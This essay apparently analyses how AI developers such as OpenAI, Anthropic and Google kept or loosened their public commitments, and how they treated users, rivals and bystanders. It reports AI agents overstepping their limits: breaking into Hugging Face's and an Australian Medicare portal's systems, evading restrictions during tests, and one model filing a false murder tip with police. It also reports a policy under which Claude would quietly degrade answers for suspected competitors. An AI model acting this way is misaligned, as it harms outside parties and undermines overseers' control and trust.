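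Economists call this a commitment problem, and the usual remedy is to have someone else enforce the promise. Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) made England the standard example. The Stuart kings repaid their loans when it suited them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million he owed bankers. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer raise or spend money without Parliament, where many lenders had seats or friends. Government debt then grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, because people had become willing to lend.

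Later historians qualified this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the government kept paying high interest for decades after 1688. David Stasavage found that it borrowed at lower interest rates when the Whigs, the party closest to its creditors, were in power, apparently because lenders trusted the new rules more when their allies were enforcing them.

The people whom AI developers promise to benefit mostly cannot enforce those promises. OpenAI began as a charity. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) points out that usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a charity's directors, and that they are too busy and understaffed to do much of it. It concludes that a social mission is credible only if the company gives outsiders powers they can actually use.

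### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity to do research for the public. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the charity. As late as 2023, OpenAI's mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

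In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more ordinary company with no cap on profits. OpenAI said that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law-review article, describes OpenAI as claiming that it can't achieve the public good without more private profit than a tax-exempt charity may allow. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider other interests besides those of shareholders. The cap was removed, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI had already dropped "safely" and the words about financial return from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

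The Foundation may have gained from the exchange if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times that amount, so that the first $1 trillion belonged to them. If the company were worth $500 billion, the Foundation would get nothing under the cap but $130 billion from a 26% stake. If it were worth $5 trillion, the Foundation would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. (Later investors had lower caps, and the Foundation also has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.) OpenAI therefore gave up the part of its promise that covered extreme success, which is the case this debate is about.

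Outside enforcement made some difference. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its parent charity give up control of the business, but in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the charity would keep control. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. However, most of the same people sit on both boards. Whitehead calls this overlap intentional in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*.

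The charity's board, which was supposed to enforce OpenAI's promise, had used its power once before, when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Their threat helped to defeat the board, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had a lot to lose, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, from the Harvard Law Review, describes the episode as possible "amoral drift", Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure.

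### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it had a few hundred employees. The policy committed the company to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. A new version in February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

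OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protections.

Rivalry is a plausible reason, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well. By 2026 its models had also come much closer to the capabilities that would have triggered a pause, so keeping the promise was more likely to mean actually pausing. The start-up in the earlier example breaks its promise for this reason, even if it has no competitors.

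Under the revised pledge, Anthropic would consider pausing if it were well ahead, so its restraint is supposed to grow with its power. But a company that far ahead would also have less to fear from breaking its word.

Anthropic kept other parts of the policy even when that put it at some disadvantage. In May 2025 it applied stricter security and misuse protections to Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. In early 2026 it put its government business at risk by refusing the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

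A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A violation costs at most $1 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

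### Google's list of things it would not build

Google was already a very large company when it published its AI principles in June 2018. Thousands of its employees had just protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some had resigned. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

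In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. It promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" instead. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Google dominated search both when it made its promise and when it broke it, so newly gained dominance doesn't explain the change well. But by 2025 it had become less dependent on dissenting staff. It cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests over a contract with Israel. Rivals were also pursuing military work, and OpenAI had removed its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. The timing doesn't show whether the staff's reduced leverage or competitors' willingness to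 do military work mattered more.

### Smaller promises, scored

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. People outside the company could not have checked whether it kept the promise, because OpenAI had never said how much computing power the 20% was.

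In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had done what they promised the Biden administration. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft. The scores cover only what outsiders can verify, and companies may do more on security than they disclose.

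At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published a policy.

Two indices that score AI developers repeatedly have moved in opposite directions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, scores how much developers disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI. Between December 2024 and December 2025, it raised OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Anthropic from C to C+. Both indices changed their criteria between editions, so the changes in scores may partly reflect the new criteria. As they grew, developers seem to have disclosed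 less while their safety work became somewhat better organised.

### Do unusual corporate structures help?

Anthropic's founders tried to solve the commitment problem inside the company. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company explained that laws and social norms had not yet adapted to AI, so it wanted its own governance to make up for some of what they lacked. It gave the power to elect a majority of its board to a new trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

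Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale, sets out the arrangement's limits. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but can choose directors who might. On thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. In the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive.

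In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is an ordinary corporation. Lévesque concludes that all three "move to the beat of the market" in the end and resolve any tension in favour of financial interests.

Three companies are too few to show that a company's structure makes no difference. Suppose an ordinary company puts profit first in 90% of hard decisions, and a special structure lowers that to 70%. If three companies with the special structure each faced one such decision, all three would choose profit 34% of the time. If the structure had no effect, all three would choose profit 73% of the time. Seeing all three choose profit would therefore be only weak evidence that the structure had no effect. Looking at more decisions would help, if they included products that a company quietly dropped as well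 as reckless launches.

The three companies also compete for the same customers, staff and investors. Strong competition would probably make their conduct similar even if each structure had some effect. Lévesque's evidence better supports the claim that a structure can give way, as OpenAI's did when it needed money. The word "any" is too strong, because OpenAI held back a finished model in 2026.

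Other scholars worry about the opposite failure. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* describes research suggesting that "mission guardians", people whom a company lets override its investors for the sake of its mission, can provoke a backlash that leaves the mission worse off. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that Unilever owned, announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territory. Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell there forever. OpenAI's board likewise lost its fight over Altman. The risk of backlash may be why Anthropic's designers let a large enough majority of investors remove the trust's power. The required majority was to grow over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

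*Coming Soon* (2026), the study's announcement, explains that Lévesque expects a stock-market listing to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to open new routes for activist shareholders. Delaware law supports the second point. Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its wider duties, and they need 2% of the shares if the company is private, but only $2 million worth if it is listed. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the listing made it possible for a small foundation to sue. Winning would still be hard, because courts give directors wide discretion in balancing the different interests.

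### The pauses of 2026

AI developers did slow down in 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got past its restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in tests.

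These pauses were a competitive risk because leads among AI models are so short that a two-week delay could mean losing first place. The pauses also matched OpenAI's written policy, which requires safeguards during development for its most dangerous category of model.

But the developers paused only after the harm, when they faced lawsuits and investigations. The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers months earlier that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), the managers answered that testing had to keep to the release schedule. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

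Developers say they would slow down more if others did too. In July more than 1,300 people signed a letter asking the American government to support an international slowdown before competition made restraint impossible, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Employees of the leading companies organised the letter. Dario Amodei made a similar appeal in September. The only step Anthropic has promised to take alone is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Thezvi notes that Anthropic, in its filing, treats the other steps as useless unless the whole industry takes them.

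The government discouraged a joint pause. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. Companies that agree to hold back products may also break competition law. A developer that wanted to keep a promise to slow down would therefore have faced pressure from its government as well as its rivals.

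### Promises to share the money

On 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed publicly for its flotation, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The flotation in November valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so the pledge is worth about $75 billion. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees donate. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes in total. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "bolder approaches may be needed" to deal with AI's effects on work.

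Several executives have made offers of this kind, some much firmer than others. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) compares three of these offers, and OpenAI's earlier transfer of shares to its Foundation is a fourth.

| Promise | Size | Who could enforce it? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of OpenAI at the restructuring | Attorneys general of two states | The Foundation owns the shares |
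| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic's own board | Announced, subject to shareholders' approval |
| Altman's public stake | 5% of OpenAI | Nobody yet | An idea that Congress would probably have to approve |
| Musk's gift to American children | One SpaceX share each, about $10.5 billion | Nobody | Promised for 2027, without details |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that Anthropic will own the fund outright. Until the fund gives something away, Anthropic will still own all the shares it commits. OpenAI's Foundation is at least a separate charity, though most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

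The fund may receive another 2% of the shares, at the board's discretion, for every 50% that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline that the company didn't disclose in October. If the value rises tenfold, the fund could receive another 10% of the shares over five steps, if each step is 50% above the last, or another 36% over 18 steps, if each step is 50% of the original baseline. Much of the promise therefore remains open until Anthropic publishes the thresholds and the fund's rules, which it said it would do later.

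The pledge is hard to explain if Anthropic cares less about others as it grows, but it could still be good business. It came when AI companies faced public anger over jobs, and it didn't put off investors, who paid more per share than Anthropic had originally asked. A company can give away a fortune without caring much about other people, as in the first section's example of cheap generosity.

### The White House accord

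The newest promises are in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models in training and use, appoint a team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results.

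Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports. On 3 December the companies agreed to have their teams and auditors in place by the end of the month. They will "aim" for the board committees to meet by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December.

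A voluntary promise can become enforceable indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it could treat a false claim to follow the accord as deception. It was already investigating several AI developers when they signed the accord. Promising less reduces a company's legal risk, which may be one reason the accord is only a page long.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a joint standards body, modelled on the one American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves. Austin objects that nobody would supervise the new body, whereas a federal agency supervises the stockbrokers' one.

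### Rivals, investors or power?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all loosened important promises between February 2025 and February 2026. All three faced closer competition, enormous computing bills and a government that wanted speed, and these shared pressures explain the timing better than growing dominance does. Google had been dominant for two decades, while Anthropic was a young company that had never led its market for long. If growing dominance were the main cause, they would probably not have moved within 12 months of each other.

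The stated reasons deserve some suspicion, because a company would blame pressure from rivals whatever its motive. But there is evidence beyond OpenAI's own word, since its 2024 investors made ending the profit cap part of their terms, and OpenAI needed their money. It gave way because it depended on investors who wanted a profit, while the public, which stood to lose, had almost no leverage except through two attorneys general.

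A developer with decisive capability would no longer face pressure from investors or rivals. Its promises might then be easier to keep, as Anthropic assumes in its revised pledge, but nobody could make it keep them. No rival for the throne forced Charles II to stop paying his bankers; he wanted the money for a war against the Dutch.

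## How have AI developers and governments used their position toward users, rivals, critics and bystanders?

AI developers' promises cover only a small part of what they do. They also set prices, choose whom to supply, and decide how soon to tell victims that an AI agent has broken into their computers. If developers' conduct depends on how much leverage people have over them, they are likely to give better treatment to people who can leave, sue, vote or embarrass them.

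### Users

AI developers have mostly cut their prices, whereas dominant sellers tend to raise them. In March 2023 OpenAI charged software developers $30 per million tokens of input to GPT-4. In August 2025 it charged $1.25 for the much more capable GPT-5. It raised the price to $1.75 with GPT-5.2 that December, and justified the increase by saying that the new model needed fewer tokens to reach a given standard. Software developers can often switch to a rival by changing a few lines of code, so OpenAI couldn't easily have charged much more than its competitors.

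People who pay a flat monthly fee find it harder to see what they are getting for it. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on paying subscribers' use of Claude. It said the limits would affect fewer than 5% of them, and that one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The limits look more like an attempt to stop losing money than exploitation of customers who can't leave. Low prices may not last, though, because OpenAI was still losing billions of dollars a year, and a firm that expects to lock customers in has a reason to charge little at first.

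Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, but only for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. The company said the revenue would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits, and promised that advertisers wouldn't influence answers or see conversations. Free users could turn the advertisements off, but then got fewer messages a day. Only about one user in 20 was paying, so OpenAI needed another way to fund everyone else's use, and showing them advertisements was milder than cutting off their access.

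In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of advertisements and used Super Bowl airtime to mock the idea of ads in chatbots. It earned most of its revenue from businesses, so this promise cost it much less than it would have cost OpenAI.

Developers have handled personal data differently for different groups of users. Until August 2025, Anthropic generally didn't train its models on consumers' conversations without their permission. It then told consumers that it would train on their conversations, and keep them for up to five years instead of 30 days, unless they turned off a setting that was on by default. Anthropic said the data would make its models safer and more capable. It exempted business customers, who negotiate contracts and spend a lot of money, although their conversations would presumably have been just as useful for that purpose.

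Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements and posts to show them. It said it would leave out sensitive subjects such as health and religion when choosing advertisements, but it offered no way to opt out. It didn't introduce the change in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, which have stricter privacy laws than most of the United States.

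### Business customers and rivals

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company two weeks earlier. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final day, the longest notice its contract provided for. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Shah and Kalia reported that OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, which helps explain why it acted so quickly.

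OpenAI had some grounds for distrust. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Musk had acknowledged in court that his company xAI used OpenAI's models to generate training data, and he called this standard in the industry. News Anyway reported that OpenAI itself signed an industry letter in 2026 that described training on another model's output as "a widely used technique" but distinguished it from unlawful copying.

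OpenAI also had a commercial motive. SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, describes OpenAI's withdrawal of its models from Cursor as using access to models to compete. Developers can still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own accounts or through cloud companies, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. That spares them much of the inconvenience. If OpenAI had acted purely out of distrust, it would probably have tried to close those routes too.

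Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. Cursor could manage without them, especially as Anthropic that same day promised it more computing capacity for Claude.

A year earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later it revoked OpenAI's access too. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice, whereas OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days. That difference is probably due more to Cursor's contract than to any goodwill from OpenAI.

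Anthropic had a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. It reversed the policy after researchers objected, according to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Customers who don't know they are getting worse answers have no reason to complain or leave, so they could put pressure on Anthropic only once the policy became known.

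### The strongest cyber tools

Developers say they restrict their strongest cyber capabilities for safety. A model that can find unknown flaws in a web browser can help criminals as well as the browser's maker. If approved defenders get it first, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, they have time to repair the flaws before anyone exploits them.

Restricting AI capabilities to approved users can hinder defenders who aren't on the list, as happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI was running without its usual filters. When Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the filters on commercial models blocked them, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to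 tell Hugging Face* identifies those models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI models without the restrictive filters.

Konwinski accepts that powerful AI could enable serious attacks, but he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work with the best models. Sharma and Monalisa, two political researchers, add that universities increasingly depend on private gatekeepers whom citizens can't vote out. The risk of attacks is a good reason to restrict access, but a public body, rather than the developer, could approve applicants and hear appeals.

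### Bystanders

Some of the organisations that AI agents have harmed had no contract with the developer and didn't know that anything had happened, so they had almost no leverage until somebody told them.

The Australian government's experience is unusually well documented because a minister released almost 100 pages of messages to parliament. Most of these dates, in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

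- **19 June 2026** (18 June in the United States): an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.
- **By 12 August**: OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- **10 September**: OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon.
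- **15 September**: the agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- **19 September**: the prime minister's office learned of the incident.
- **24 September**: Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.
- **October**: OpenAI apologised.

OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no sign of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese still said the company had taken "way too long" to report the incident. He said Altman admitted that the company's procedures were "not up to scratch".

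On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, along with six reports that left out the Australian case. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track for security reasons (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Announcing an unrepaired flaw invites attackers, which is a fair reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the people who have to repair it.

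The Australian government had its own interest in when the breach became public. A Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about it unless both parties consented.

OpenAI told Hugging Face much sooner, but mostly because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attack at a time when the company did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware that its own models had carried out the attack. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

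OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 24 July, Anthropic identified three organisations that Claude models had broken into, the first in April, and it notified them on 27 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two it reached hadn't noticed anything, so it could probably have kept the break-ins quiet. A wider review of 481 million transcripts later found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

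Anthropic was slower to alert the Philadelphia police. On 18 July its Claude Haiku 4.5 model, which was practising tasks on randomly chosen websites, sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade logging in or buying anything but didn't rule out filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

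| Affected party | Developer | Days from discovery to notice | Days from the agent's action to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | About 1 | About 10 |
| Three organisations, one not yet reached | Anthropic | 3 | 88 to 117 for the earliest |
| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 9 | 81 |
| Services Australia | OpenAI | At least 29 | 84 |

A developer that cared only about itself would weigh the embarrassment of telling an affected party against the risk of being found out. If, for example, being caught after staying silent would hurt it ten times as much as telling, it would be better off staying silent when the chance of being caught was below 10%. Hugging Face had already called in law enforcement, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Services Australia had noticed nothing, yet OpenAI eventually told it. OpenAI may have put some weight on the agency's interests, or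 it may have thought the story would come out anyway. The month's delay may reflect a huge backlog of runs to review, and apparently no law set a deadline.

Hugging Face could also make demands in public. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Few people would have heard about the same request from an obscure company.

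Besides the false tip, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported. After Anthropic disclosed the tip and other incidents, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, declared that notifying victims and repairing the harm was "not optional", VandeHei and Allen reported. But it didn't specify any penalty or say how it would check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting.

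Australia is preparing an AI safety law for 2027. Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any existing Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. A legal deadline for disclosure would give victims leverage even before they knew they had been harmed, because a court could punish a developer whose silence was discovered years later.

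### Critics and lawmakers

Critics of AI companies usually have little money, but they can influence journalists, legislators and courts. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI used subpoenas to demand documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing the groups.

OpenAI sent one subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had backed an AI safety bill in California. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered it to his home one evening in August, and that it demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about the group's funding, but its reason for requesting messages about the California bill is less clear. Encode refused to hand them over, and Calvin said OpenAI never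 replied.

The subpoenas did some harm even without producing documents. The Midas Project, another of the seven, said that insurers had refused to cover it because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoenas didn't stop Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also among the seven, from suing OpenAI in 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

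AI companies and their owners have also spent heavily on politics. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to News Anyway. Election spending is far larger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that wants a single set of light national rules instead of many state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The fund argues that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China.

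In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It had also endorsed California's SB 53, the safety law that took effect in January 2026. Under the decision rule, a company lowers the penalties it can expect by paying to defeat politicians who would regulate it. Supporting regulation raises those penalties for the company as well as its rivals. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law gives little support to critics who suspect that large companies back regulation because small ones can't afford to comply.

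### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also have power over AI developers. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and kill targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law already limited the armed forces, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI, and that today's models weren't reliable enough to control weapons alone.

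After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is aimed at foreign adversaries and would stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

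The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other companies. Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Anthropic's leverage came mostly from the courts, and it could afford a long lawsuit.

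### Chips and models for other countries

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, which lets the US government decide which countries can buy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, and China, Russia and a few others could buy almost nothing. Everyone else faced limits, including friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the most powerful AI in the United States and its closest allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. It said the rule would burden American companies and treat dozens of friendly countries as second-tier.

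China regained access to some chips after using its own leverage. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, had begun restricting exports of these metals and of the magnets made from them, which carmakers and arms manufacturers use. In July the United States agreed to allow H20 sales again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the magnet deal. In December Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200, and the American government would take 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia had lobbied for both decisions, and officials argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, so rare earths may not have been decisive.

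The US government has also restricted finished models. Its export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic restored the model with a filter that blocked one way of searching for software flaws. Foreign businesses that relied on the model had little influence over either decision.

### Did leverage help?

Seven of these episodes allow a rough comparison between people with more leverage and people with less. In five of them, more leverage went with better treatment:

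- Anthropic exempted business customers from its new data terms but not consumers.
- Meta spared users in places with strict privacy laws.
- OpenAI showed advertisements to free users but not to those on its dearer plans.
- Cursor got far more notice than Windsurf.
- China got chips after restricting rare earths that it couldn't get before.

Both comparisons of notification times show the opposite. OpenAI took about a month less to notify Hugging Face than to notify a national government, and Anthropic notified three private organisations faster than it notified a police force.

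If leverage made no difference, five or more of seven comparisons would still favour the group with more leverage about 23% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that, because these are well-publicised episodes and nobody has a full list from which to draw a fair sample. All seven also come from just three companies and one government. Some of the differences have other explanations. Free users see advertisements partly because they pay nothing, and the comparison between Cursor and Windsurf involves two different suppliers.

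## What observations would confirm or refute the predictions for AI developers?

AI developers have made nearly all their choices so far in a close race, where most of the explanations predict the same conduct. A company that drops a safety pledge may fear losing to a rival, or it may have noticed that nobody can make it keep the pledge. These explanations predict different conduct once the company has a lead that its rivals can't soon close. If competition was the reason, the company can now behave better without falling behind. The dependence effect predicts that it will behave worse, because people have fewer alternatives and it loses less by treating them badly.

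This contrast applies to sacrifices a developer makes for people who aren't its customers, such as delaying a risky model or warning the victim of a break-in. It doesn't apply to prices. Rivals hold prices down, so both accounts predict that a secure lead would raise them.

### Predictions that could fail

| Explanation | When a lead widens | When the lead closes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
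| Competition alone | The developer takes better care of outsiders, because it can afford to | It cuts corners again | Outsiders fare worse under a secure lead |
| Dependence | Conduct worsens towards people who have lost leverage | Conduct recovers soon after they regain it | People who lost leverage fare no worse than people who kept it |
| Corruption | Conduct slowly worsens towards everyone, under the same managers | Recovery is slow or incomplete | Conduct holds steady through a long lead, or recovers at once |
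| Revelation | Conduct changes quickly, and by different amounts at different companies | Outward conduct recovers | A company's earlier treatment of powerless people doesn't predict its conduct as leader |
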